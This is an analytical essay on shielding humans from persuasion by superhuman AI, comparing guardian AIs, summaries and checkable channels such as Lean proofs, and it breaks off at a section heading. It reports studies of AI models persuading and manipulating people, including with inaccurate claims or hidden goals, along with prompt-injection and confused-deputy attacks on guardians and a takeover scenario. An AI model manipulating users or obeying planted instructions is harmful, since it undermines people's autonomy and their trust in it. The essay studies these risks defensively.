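# Mediated contact between humans and superhuman minds: guardians, checked channels and the problem of dependence

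## What mediated contact is and why it is proposed

Mediated contact is a proposed way for humans to communicate with minds far more capable than their own. People would communicate with such a mind only through an intermediary, which could be an AI system that works for the human reader, a summary, or a channel that lets through only certain kinds of message at a limited pace. The aim is to benefit from what the stronger mind knows without letting it steer the people who listen. Nobody has yet tried this with such a mind, so most of the evidence is indirect.

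Suppose a hospital doctor receives two messages from a superhuman mind. One sets out a new theory of why a common autoimmune disease flares up and names a cheap drug that should prevent the attacks. The other argues that digital minds should have the vote in her country. She wants the theory, if it is right, because her patients would suffer less. She is wary of the argument because, if it convinced her, she could not tell whether the case was good or whether its author just knew which considerations move people like her. But the two messages are less different than they look, because the theory comes with advice about whom to treat and which side effects to accept, and after a year of excellent medical advice she may well be readier to believe the same author on politics.

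The superhuman mind in this story is the *source*, whose knowledge humans want and whose influence they fear. An *intermediary* is any person, AI system or institution that the source's messages must pass through to reach the doctor. A *guardian* is an AI intermediary that screens, explains or blocks messages on behalf of a particular person or community. A *checkable channel* passes only content whose correctness someone can test without trusting the sender. The standard example is a formal proof, since a computer can verify every step. A *slowed channel* limits how much, how often or in what form the source may communicate.

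Suppose the doctor chooses a guardian. She wants it to stop *undue influence*, meaning a change in her beliefs or aims that she would reject if she understood how it came about. How well it can do this depends partly on *parity*, meaning that the guardian can predict a message's effect on her as well as the source can. It also depends on *loyalty*, meaning that the guardian serves her interests and considered values, and no one else's. She has fallen into *dependence* if, after some years, she can no longer judge, correct or do without the guardian.

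### The setting, and where the proposal comes from

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2020) describe the world in which such a choice would arise. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population does in centuries, and digital minds could come to vastly outnumber humans. Software also runs as fast as its hardware allows. They think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would have nearly seventeen hours to consider its reply for every minute the doctor spends reading.

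That paper is about the moral claims of such minds and how to share resources with them, but the same facts also matter for conversation. Humans would be a small and slow minority among those with something to say, and on Bostrom and Shulman's view they should expect to remain one. In a later list of theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman look favourably on a division that leaves humans 0.01 percent of all resources, because this would still make them astronomically rich. They also want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and play a major role in shaping the future, so cutting off contact is hardly an option for them. Humans will live alongside such minds, and the open question is on what terms they will talk.

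*Propositions* is a set of short claims that its two authors put forward "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse with confidence. Under a heading about the malleability of minds, it raises the possibility that powerful AIs (or people wielding them) could easily persuade humans. It lists this alongside neurotechnology that adjusts human motives and the direct reprogramming of digital minds, so it treats extreme persuasion as another way of altering a mind, with or without its owner's consent.

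The safeguards follow from that grouping. Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards of informed consent, restrictions on some kinds of mental modification, better cybersecurity, and norms, laws and technical standards against exploitative dealings between AIs and humans. For digital minds, they also propose having an earlier saved copy inspect a later change and approve or veto it. For humans, they propose limits on exposure to extreme AI persuasion. People might have to use "special interfaces or guardian AIs" when they deal with highly persuasive systems, or with environments that such systems have significantly modified. Society might also restrict the deployment of extreme persuasive abilities until finer-grained defences are ready. In a separate passage on disinformation, they mention AI guardians or personal assistants that help people evaluate other AIs' arguments.

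Bostrom and Shulman give little more detail than this. They are most definite about the order of events, with blunt restrictions early and more discriminating tools later. They do not say how a guardian would detect a manipulative argument or who would build the guardian. Elsewhere in the document they discuss trust, through "treaty bots" that enforce agreements and chains of human trust in an AI's honesty, but they do not apply either idea to guardians. The proposal is best read as an unfinished part of a larger plan, which others can try to work out.

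### What each design takes out of a message

Three designs compete for the slot, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask what each removes.

An advocate (a guardian in the full sense) removes whatever it judges harmful to the person it represents. It might pass the doctor the whole drug theory in the source's own words, with a note that the section on side effects is oddly brief. It might hold back half of the argument about voting, or attach the best counterarguments. This protection depends on the guardian's judgement. Any manipulation it fails to recognise reaches the doctor, who may read it with less suspicion because her guardian let it pass.

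A summary removes the source's wording, tone, order, choice of examples, flattery and length. If the source's influence depends on exact phrasing, this removes much of it. However, the source's selection of claims survives. If a source lists five true advantages of digital suffrage and omits a sixth, damaging consideration, an honest summary of it will omit that consideration too. The summariser also makes its own choices about what matters, and the doctor cannot see them unless she reads the original.

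A slowed or structured channel restricts the form of what the source sends, without assessing its intent. It might limit the source to a set number of words a week, rule out live conversation, or allow only answers to questions that humans have posed or answers from a fixed menu. A checkable channel is the strictest version, because it drops all content that outsiders cannot test for themselves. It could carry part of the drug theory, as predictions for a laboratory to test, but little of the political argument, since no test settles who ought to vote. The intermediary doesn't need to be very intelligent to run such a channel, but readers need a lot of patience to use it.

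The designs combine easily. For example, a guardian could write the summary, and a rule could limit how often it does so. But each design can fail in its own way, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Undue influence and honest persuasion

All three designs are supposed to keep undue influence out and let honest persuasion in, but the two are hard to separate. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites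 the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A filter would lose good evidence if it blocked the coach and let in the shaming if it didn't. Rational persuasion can also cause harm on its own. Someone may follow sound advice and give a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The definition of undue influence used here depends on whether the person would reject the change if she saw how it came about, rather than on the method used. This handles the coach fairly well, since some clients would not mind the shaming and others would be furious. But a skilful source might change the standards by which the person judges, so that she later approves of the whole process. Bostrom and Shulman worry about the same thing when they warn against early choices that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse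 them. It seems sensible to use her standards from before the contact, but that means guessing what her earlier self would have said, and a change of mind can surprise an earlier self even when the reasons for it are excellent.

### How persuasive AI systems already are

The case for mediation depends on machines being able to change human opinion more than slightly. Two large sets of experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions show that they can, and roughly by how much.

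Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults converse with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each participant to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and were compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The estimated effect of the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the outset. Personal data added less than half a point on average. The models persuaded most when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but this made the claims less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with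 16 percent on average.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on the open question of whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. The strongest human team consisted of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In text chats they shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate test, professional fundraisers raised the average gift to Save the Children from a £1 bonus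 by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half each to write, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This is direct evidence that slowing a channel can limit persuasion, though the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a very good debater. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the other party had made things up. This kind of influence looks like rational persuasion from the outside, so a guardian watching for scare tactics would find little to object to.

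Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also tested that suspicion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, some talked to a model given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, and the rest read one-sided information cards. On public policy, the first model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent. Both models swayed more people than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On health, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already leaned towards, while the model told to manipulate was better than either at reversing preferences.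 The number of manipulative cues is therefore a poor measure of influence, and the doctor cannot assume that findings about the political message apply to the medical one.

These effects fall far short of total control of a mind. A chat of about 15 minutes shifts the average opinion by perhaps a seventh of the scale, among paid volunteers who agreed to the conversation. Most of the shift then fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Size alone is also unlikely to add much, since the 2025 study's best-fitting curve showed a gain of about three points for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

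These figures may overstate or understate how persuasive a source would be. Sceptics doubt that persuasion has much room left to grow. On the other hand, the models in these experiments were not superhuman minds in the sense at issue, and they had a single conversation per topic with a stranger, whereas a source might have years with someone who already trusts it. The 2026 paper lists the question of whether the effects of repeated conversations add up as future work. The experiments also measured only whether people were persuaded, not whether they would have rejected the change on learning how it came about. They support the limited premise that AI can already persuade people in writing better than the best humans available, and that people are bad at telling which of its claims are false. Even a small push in one direction would be worth guarding against if it were repeated across a whole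 population.

### The questions that divide the positions

Four questions separate those who would trust an intermediary from those who would not, and the doctor faces all of them.

- Can a guardian weaker than the source recognise the source's manipulation at all?
- How much of the benefit, in her case a working drug and the understanding behind it, survives the filter?
- How could she or anyone else know that the intermediary is loyal?
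- What becomes of her, and of a society of people like her, once they depend on it?

Defenders of a personal guardian need good answers to the first and third questions, while those who favor narrow channels try to keep these two from arising much and expect to do worse on the second as a result.

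## The case for a personal guardian AI

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with one branch in which a superhuman AI takes over the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the story gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Buterin describes how people could protect themselves against engineered diseases and hacking, then turns to persuasion, which could undo those defences if an AI convinced people that they didn't need air filters or secure software.

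He suggests two remedies. The first is a less monolithic information system, and he thinks the internet is already fragmenting in that direction. The second is AI that runs on people's own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A super-persuader would then have to get past "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer".

The argument depends heavily on the words "slightly less". Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, which is why he wants capable AI to spread widely. He also doubts that everyone could have such an analyser soon, so his more modest goal is to have one for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. He calls his arguments speculative, and his only working examples are "scattered pilots", including a Taiwanese app that checks messages.

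Still, there are decent reasons to think a somewhat weaker ally could help a lot. The doctor's worst handicap is time, because the source can think for hours while she reads for a minute. A guardian that runs at a similar speed removes most of this disadvantage. It may also know things the source doesn't, such as what she wrote in her diary last spring or what the source told her colleagues. The source must also satisfy two readers. The wording that would move the doctor most may also alarm her guardian, in which case the source has to use milder wording. Buterin's two remedies support each other, because a trick that works on one guardian may fail on a neighbour's if the two run different models.

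People already make arrangements like this with each other. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) describes trying to phone his great-aunt and always finding her voicemail full. She had stopped trusting herself to deal with phone scams, and her daughter now screened everything. Gwern asks why he should expect to do any better in a few years, when the callers are far cleverer than today's scammers. His great-aunt gave up some privacy and convenience but kept her savings and her contact with the family, which is roughly the bargain a guardian offers.

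### One message, step by step

Suppose the doctor has prescribed the new drug for a year and it works. The source now sends her a message in which every statement is true. It tells her that attacks among her patients have fallen by a third, thanks her for her careful records, mentions that digital minds did most of the analysis, and adds that her medical association will vote next week on a motion to support digital suffrage.

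The guardian has to intercept this message before she sees any of it. That requires access to her mail, phone and chats, and even then the source might reach her through a colleague who has no guardian. Opening the message is also risky for the guardian, because the text may contain a *prompt injection*, which is wording planted so that an AI mistakes it for a command. A prudent design would have an isolated copy of the guardian read the original and pass on only a short report.

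Several automated systems could then examine the message and tell the doctor what effect the sender probably intends, before she decides whether to read it. To estimate the effect, the guardian needs a model of how she in particular responds. It can then compare her predicted response to the message with her predicted response to a plain version, which keeps the same facts, adds the relevant ones the source left out, and removes the thanks and well-chosen timing. Suppose she currently rates her support for digital suffrage at 40 out of 100, and the guardian predicts that the message would raise this to 60 and the plain version to 45 (the numbers are invented). Then 15 of the 20 points come from how the source selected and presented its material. A sound argument should keep most of its force when it is restated plainly and completed, so a large gap is a reason for suspicion. But the guardian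 chooses which missing facts count as relevant, so the plain version isn't a neutral baseline.

The guardian then has five options:

- It can pass the message on unchanged, which costs the doctor nothing if the prediction was right.
- It can annotate it, for instance with a note that the thanks and the timing account for most of the likely effect.
- It can rephrase it, which removes the source's wording but makes the guardian a co-author.
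- It can delay it until after the association's vote, or deliver the medical part now and the rest later.
- It can block it, and risk losing the news about her patients.

The guardian's best response depends on what is wrong with the message. It should correct a false claim and handle a threat according to the policy its user chose before anyone was threatening her. It should delay messages that rely on timing, such as praise that arrives a week before a vote.

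Finally, the guardian records what the source tried and which of its claims held up. Ten messages that all push the user in the same direction suggest a campaign, even if each one, such as a warm thank-you, would prove nothing alone. The guardian should keep separate records for subjects such as medicine and politics, so that a year of good drug advice doesn't lead it to trust the source on voting rights. Senders could also be required to post a deposit or accept legal liability for manipulation, so that they would face a penalty even if the guardian recognised an attempt only afterwards.

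The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* had already listed personal filters of this kind as a possible defence, along with banning manipulative systems or adding disclaimers to them. A ban requires a public authority to decide for everyone which systems manipulate. With her own filter, the doctor can set a strict threshold for politics and a loose one for medicine, and her neighbour can do the opposite. This freedom to choose makes the personal design attractive, especially to people who distrust their government about as much as they distrust the source.

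### What people already have on their phones

Several tools in Taiwan already intercept messages and look them up. Nieman Lab's *Line is another chat app rife with spam, scams, and bad information* (2018) describes Cofacts, a chatbot to which people forward dubious messages from the chat app Line. Volunteer editors assess each message, and the bot sends their answer to the person who asked and to anyone who asks about it later. Dr.Message needs less effort from its users. PDIS's *Dr.Message counters disinformation* explains that people can add it to a group chat, where it sees the group's messages and can assess text, links and even stickers.

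Buterin's example is Message Checker, an app from the Taiwanese company Gogolook, which he says scans messages locally on the phone. According to mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app*, a report on its October 2023 launch in Taiwan, the app collects notifications from different messaging services and checks them against a fraud database, fact-checking organisations and a blockchain monitoring service. It flags phishing links, suspicious messages and cryptocurrency addresses, and a test function summarises the day's messages. Gogolook has since added similar features to its caller-identification app, Whoscall. Manila Bulletin's *Revamped anti-scam app seen to address evolving scam threat* (2025) reports, citing the company, that the revamped app automatically warns users when they open a fake website and lets them upload screenshots to check.

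Neither report measures how many people the apps saved from fraud. Taiwan's digital ministry told the Taipei Times (2025) that AI scanning had cut fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. This is the ministry's own figure, with no comparison group, and it comes from a state scanning public content rather than a guardian reading one person's messages. An official also said that the fraudsters' tactics keep evolving.

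These tools mostly recognise things that someone has already identified as bad, such as a known link or a rumour that a fact-checker has examined. The source's message to the doctor contains nothing like this and would pass every check, because the apps do not predict how a true and friendly message will affect a particular reader. They are more useful as evidence that people will let software read their private messages if they are afraid enough of losing money, and that the software can access messages across several services.

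Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has described an "ecosystem" of competing tools, including products from the security firm Trend Micro and from the company behind Whoscall, that all send material to one dashboard, where professional fact-checkers trace its origin. This sharing saves a lot of effort, but users who think they have several independent guardians may be relying on one set of judgements. Anyone who deceives the fact-checkers can mislead the users of every tool at once.

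### Catching the user before she acts

*Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, describes five tools under the name "angels-on-the-shoulder". Three of them would help the doctor, each at a different moment.

*Deep briefing* would help before she forms an opinion. She tells the system which decision she faces. It asks what matters to her, searches her mail for background if she allows it, and does preliminary research. It then looks at precedents, works out who has an interest in the outcome, tests the options for weak points and lists what is still unknown. She gets a short brief with a confidence level for each point, and can expand any part of it. For the suffrage motion, she would start from her own question instead of the source's letter. A good brief might also include considerations the source left out, because the system searches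 independently.

*Reflection scaffolding* is meant to help the user separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. The system lets her do most of the talking and occasionally asks a question or pushes back. Forethought would keep the system's psychological map of her encrypted and on her own device, which seems wise because the map would be very useful to a manipulator.

The tool that Forethought calls a *guardian angel* monitors a user's mail, chat and documents for actions she may regret. Some detectors look for legal, financial, ethical or personal risks, and others look for signs that she is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the system may do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question, give a full warning or, if she has agreed to it, alert someone she trusts. A simple first version would be a mail plug-in that detects an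 angry reply and suggests sending it tomorrow.

Unlike the mechanism above, which checks what she reads, this guardian watches what she does. If the source has influenced her through a colleague, a film or a hundred small remarks, a filter on her inbox will have missed it, but a guardian that notices her drafting an uncharacteristic speech to the medical association could still ask her about it. The guardian could miss a slow change of opinion, though, because such a change may never produce any single action that looks regrettable. The two would therefore work better together than either would alone.

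Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. It gives no sharp test for telling the two apart, perhaps because none exists. The same cue that reminds the doctor of her own standards could train her to keep quiet if someone else set the standards. Forethought advises showing where information comes from and keeping data secure. Because people may find a guardian paternalistic, it also suggests presenting the tool as a way of catching silly mistakes, which might help adoption but would not make the tool less paternalistic.

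Adoption is also a difficulty. Forethought thinks people will tolerate an always-on guardian only if it is very reliable, since frequent false alarms would annoy them. It also worries that the people who most need help with reflection, notably decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories, may be the least likely to accept it. Buterin is more hopeful about these people because, in his experience, many are already comfortable consulting several AIs. Both could be right, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion takes much less humility than letting it interrupt you.

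### A model of one person

In an essay begun in December 2025 and last revised in June 2026, Gwern proposes a language model trained to emulate a single person's personality, values and preferences. The model would screen all of that person's incoming messages for sophisticated attacks and do much of their work.

Gwern first complains that ordinary chatbots have one general-purpose helpful character and follow whatever text is in front of them, with little regard for who put it there. An attacker can therefore make one into what security researchers call a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its legitimate powers on someone else's behalf. He thinks a model that knows whom it represents would be much harder to fool. If a message told the doctor's guardian to send her patients' files to a stranger, the guardian would treat it as she would treat a phishing email, because she would never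 want to do that.

Gwern would build the guardian by training a model on everything the person has written and updating it as new text arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Several versions would run side by side, and where they disagreed, the guardian would ask the person and train on the answer. He draws on research into *imitation learning*, in which a learner acts, an expert corrects it in the situations it gets into, and it retrains on the corrections. Mathematical results limit how much worse such a learner can do than the expert. Gwern thinks this approach could take a guardian past 99 percent autonomy without solving AI alignment in general. He considers questions of right and wrong manageable because "you just ask your principal!", meaning the person the guardian serves.

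The guardian is supposed to follow three principles. It must enhance the person, not replace them. It must leave them mentally sovereign, so any steering has to derive from the person, not from a company's terms of service or an idea of social harmony. And it should help them develop their own ideals, so that it has something worth emulating. Gwern wants it to ask many questions at the start and fewer later, until it asks only a handful of hard ones each day.

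The weak point of this design is that someone may already have influenced the person who answers the questions. The mathematical results concern how well the guardian matches the doctor's answers. If the source gradually changes those answers, a guardian that keeps learning from her will learn the change too, and its agreement with her will look like confirmation. Gwern expects that value drift can stay slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a human lifetime, but he is thinking mainly of drift in the model. His design does allow a better answer. It keeps an append-only log of every interaction in order, and the model can be retrained from that log at any time. In principle, the doctor could rebuild her guardian as it was before she first heard from the source and use that version to evaluate her new opinions. Bostrom and Shulman proposed much the same check for digital minds.

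Gwern rates his confidence in the proposal as "possible", presents the resistance to prompt attacks as speculation, and says that such a guardian probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent AIs. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat messages. Few people have that much of their own writing, although he hopes that well-chosen questions could replace most of it.

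Gwern also disagrees with Buterin about where a guardian should run. He calls local models a dangerous temptation, because people don't want to maintain servers and a house is a poor place to keep one. He prefers tamper-proof machines in a data centre, reached through end-to-end encryption, with hardware that lets the user verify what software is running. He would aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and estimates that running three constantly updated models side by side costs more than six times as much as running one ordinary model. The disagreement matters because Buterin's argument only works if the guardian is nearly as capable as the source, and a guardian on the doctor's phone, though easier to keep private, will be weaker. Gwern's version has a better chance of keeping up, but most people could not afford it until the price falls.

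### An advocate with no other employer

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, focus more on who controls an agent than on its character. They write about AI agents that browse, shop and communicate for people, and they expect the big internet companies to supply most of them. Such an agent would know its user as well as a close friend does, but work for someone else. The paper does not discuss a superhuman source, but their concern still applies, because such a source could reach the user through whoever else the guardian works for.

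They classify intermediaries by three features. An intermediary may represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does. It may work for the person's benefit or for someone else's. And it may simply carry messages or shape what is possible between the two sides. Today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and shape the relationship. An *agent advocate* would represent its user and act only in her interests. It could visit a platform on her behalf and bring back what she wanted without the tracking and advertisements.

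Much of the proposal concerns the institutions around the agent. Credentials would record what an agent is built on, what it can do and which person or company is responsible for it. They could also include a commitment to act as a fiduciary, putting the user's interests first. Clearinghouses would mediate between agents to prevent manipulation and prompt injection, and would offer some remedy when these occur. Users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. That rule would exclude a superhuman source, so the doctor would have to make an exception for it. The exception would at least be explicit, and a clearinghouse could attach conditions to it.

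Kapoor and colleagues want publicly funded AI models and computing power so that small companies can build advocates without depending on a rival's goodwill. They also want rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why such rules might be necessary in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*. Platforms earn money from human attention, and an agent that reads on someone's behalf takes that attention away. Charging for data access stops agents that use official interfaces, but not those that click and scroll through a website as a person would. A platform might therefore plant features that make an agent scroll pointlessly or steer it towards promoted products, without alarming human visitors. This is a forecast, and Lin and colleagues say they don't endorse such tactics. But by their argument, a guardian may face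 opposition from the companies whose platforms carry its messages, as well as from the source.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, that companies which start out loyal to their users may not stay so, and that making an agent loyal to its user is "far from solved". They argue that every step away from platform control still helps, even if nobody reaches the ideal. This is convincing for shopping and search, where a half-loyal agent might cost its user some money. With a superhuman source, a half-loyal guardian could be worse than none, since the doctor would trust it and be less careful herself.

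### Divided wishes and unfriendly copies

All of these designs assume that the guardian has something definite to be loyal to. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing Gwern's essay, asks what a guardian should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and she wants both. The same commenter mentions people losing their faith or leaving a marriage, who would want help to stay at one time and help to leave at another.

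Gwern would say to ask her, but her answer depends on when the guardian asks. Forethought has a better rule for this case, which is to aim for what she will endorse later and to treat haste and fatigue as warning signs. If she says every Monday morning that she wants to stop, the guardian has good reason to make betting harder on Saturday night. She could also set the rule herself in advance, as some gamblers do when they ask casinos to bar them. Another participant in the discussion suggests letting users customise such matters while companies add a few firm limits, but those limits would reintroduce the outside influence Gwern wants to exclude.

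The marriage is harder because neither wish is a passing impulse. She may come to endorse whichever choice she makes, in which case the guardian can't use her later endorsement to decide which wish to favor. I think the defensible course for a guardian here is to lay out the considerations, ask questions and leave the decision to her.

That restraint has a drawback, because the source will not show the same restraint. Someone with two sincere wishes can be manipulated through either one, and the source can strengthen either wish while telling her only the truth.

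Another commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Guardian Angels* objects to emulation itself, because a copy of someone's values need not be that person's ally. Many values refer to the person who holds them. The doctor wants to keep her post and have her colleagues' respect. A model that copies these wishes exactly may seek a post and respect for itself, which would make it her rival. Gwern says that the guardian would emulate its user's outputs "but with higher quality". The commenter replies that this description glosses over most of the alignment problem, since anyone who could make an emulated human smarter, keep it friendly to the original and avoid corrupting its values would already have solved nearly all of it.

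Gwern's essay has a partial answer. His guardian trains on one person's situation, checks with her when unsure and learns from each correction, so a rivalrous tendency might show up early as a series of bad guesses. That could work while she can see the guardian's mistakes, but it is less reassuring once the guardian is much more capable than she is and handles most of her affairs unseen.

The commenter would prefer to keep a single assistant character, so that researchers can concentrate their efforts on it, and configure it to serve a particular person. The assistant would then care about the doctor's standing because it is hers, and would have none of its own to defend. This deals with the rivalry but gives up the feature Gwern was counting on for security, since attackers have learned to fool general-purpose assistants. A third commenter doubts that the feature would provide much security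 anyway. Attackers would disguise their orders as new information about the user's personality, and a guardian eager to learn who she is might believe them.

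## The case for narrow channels: only what can be checked, and only slowly

A guardian has to judge what it reads, which is why people dispute whether it should copy the doctor or merely serve her. A narrow channel avoids most of that judgement. It passes only messages that meet a fixed test, or up to a fixed number of messages a month, and applies the same rule to well-meaning and hostile sources. If it passes files with valid proofs and drops all others, the doctor has much less reason to worry about what the intermediary wants.

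### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose the source tells her that 54,173,879 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, but doesn't name them. She could look for them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. After nearly 900 divisions she would reach 6,841, which divides the number exactly. If the source sends her the pair 6,841 and 7,919 instead, she can multiply them once and be just as certain.

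The gap in difficulty between checking factors and finding them grows with the size of the numbers. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover those primes from their product within a human lifetime. The check also works whether the sender is kind, hostile or flattering, because 6,841 times 7,919 comes to the same number in every case. This is why a weak mind can safely accept some kinds of help from a much stronger one.

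Most of what the doctor wants to know doesn't come in this form. The idea extends much further in mathematics, though, because a proof is a list of small steps that a checker can go through one at a time, however hard they were to find.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

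```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that if two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, are each twice some number (the symbol ∃ means "there is"), then so is their sum. The last three lines prove this by naming the two halves *k* and *m* and using *k* + *m* as half of the sum.

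Lean expands this script into a fully explicit proof in which every step names the rule it uses. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the expanded version, roughly as follows:

1. It confirms that the statement is well formed, so that nobody has, for example, tried to add a number to a theorem.
2. It accepts the two assumptions, *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*.
3. It confirms that *k* + *m* is a natural number and can therefore serve as *n*.
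4. It substitutes for *a* and *b*, which leaves 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) to prove.
5. It confirms that this equation is an instance of the rule `Nat.mul_add`, which it has checked before.
6. It compares the result with the theorem as stated and rejects the proof if the two differ.

If the author had offered *k* times *m* by mistake, the fifth step would fail and Lean would reject the whole proof. The kernel's result doesn't depend on how the script was written, so the system that wrote it can be enormous and unreliable. The doctor has to trust only the kernel, and anyone who doubts it can write an independent one and compare the results. But an author can use the keyword `sorry` to skip part of a proof, or add a convenient axiom, so a well-designed channel rejects files that do either.

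Until recently, writing research mathematics in a form that a computer can check took too much work for most people. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, together with a version in the proof language Lean. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise the paper by hand, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes twenty times as much work as a page of a textbook, and the comparison is between human labour and a machine's elapsed time. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the saving is very large. A capable source could attach a formal proof to almost any theorem it sent, and humans could reasonably refuse theorems that came without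 one.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI soon provided a much larger test when it posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal version. The figures may differ because OpenAI had added some formal versions by then, or because the two counts measure different things.

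The first errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related papers. It reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) points out that all three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. Supporters of checkable channels would expect this, but three related papers that share one mistake are a small sample.

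One reader also tried something closer to a guardian. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the release. The model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Someone with no other evidence could not have told which of the two AI systems was right. A Lean proof of the same theorem would have settled whether it was true.

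Many mathematicians were unhappy for a different reason. The same article describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had already warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a warning from Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, that proofs, once scarce, could start arriving faster than people can review them.

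The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted was milder. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process and said people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help.

A correct but unreadable proof is close to ideal for someone whose main fear is undue influence, because it establishes a fact and gives the source hardly any opportunity to charm anyone. People can use the fact at once and work out the reasons in their own time, just as an engineer can run a faster algorithm without following the proof that it works. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn how to think about a subject, and they can't learn that from a proof they can't read. Humans may need years to work out an explanation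 themselves, and an explanation from the source is exactly the kind of message that the channel was supposed to keep out.

### What a valid proof leaves open

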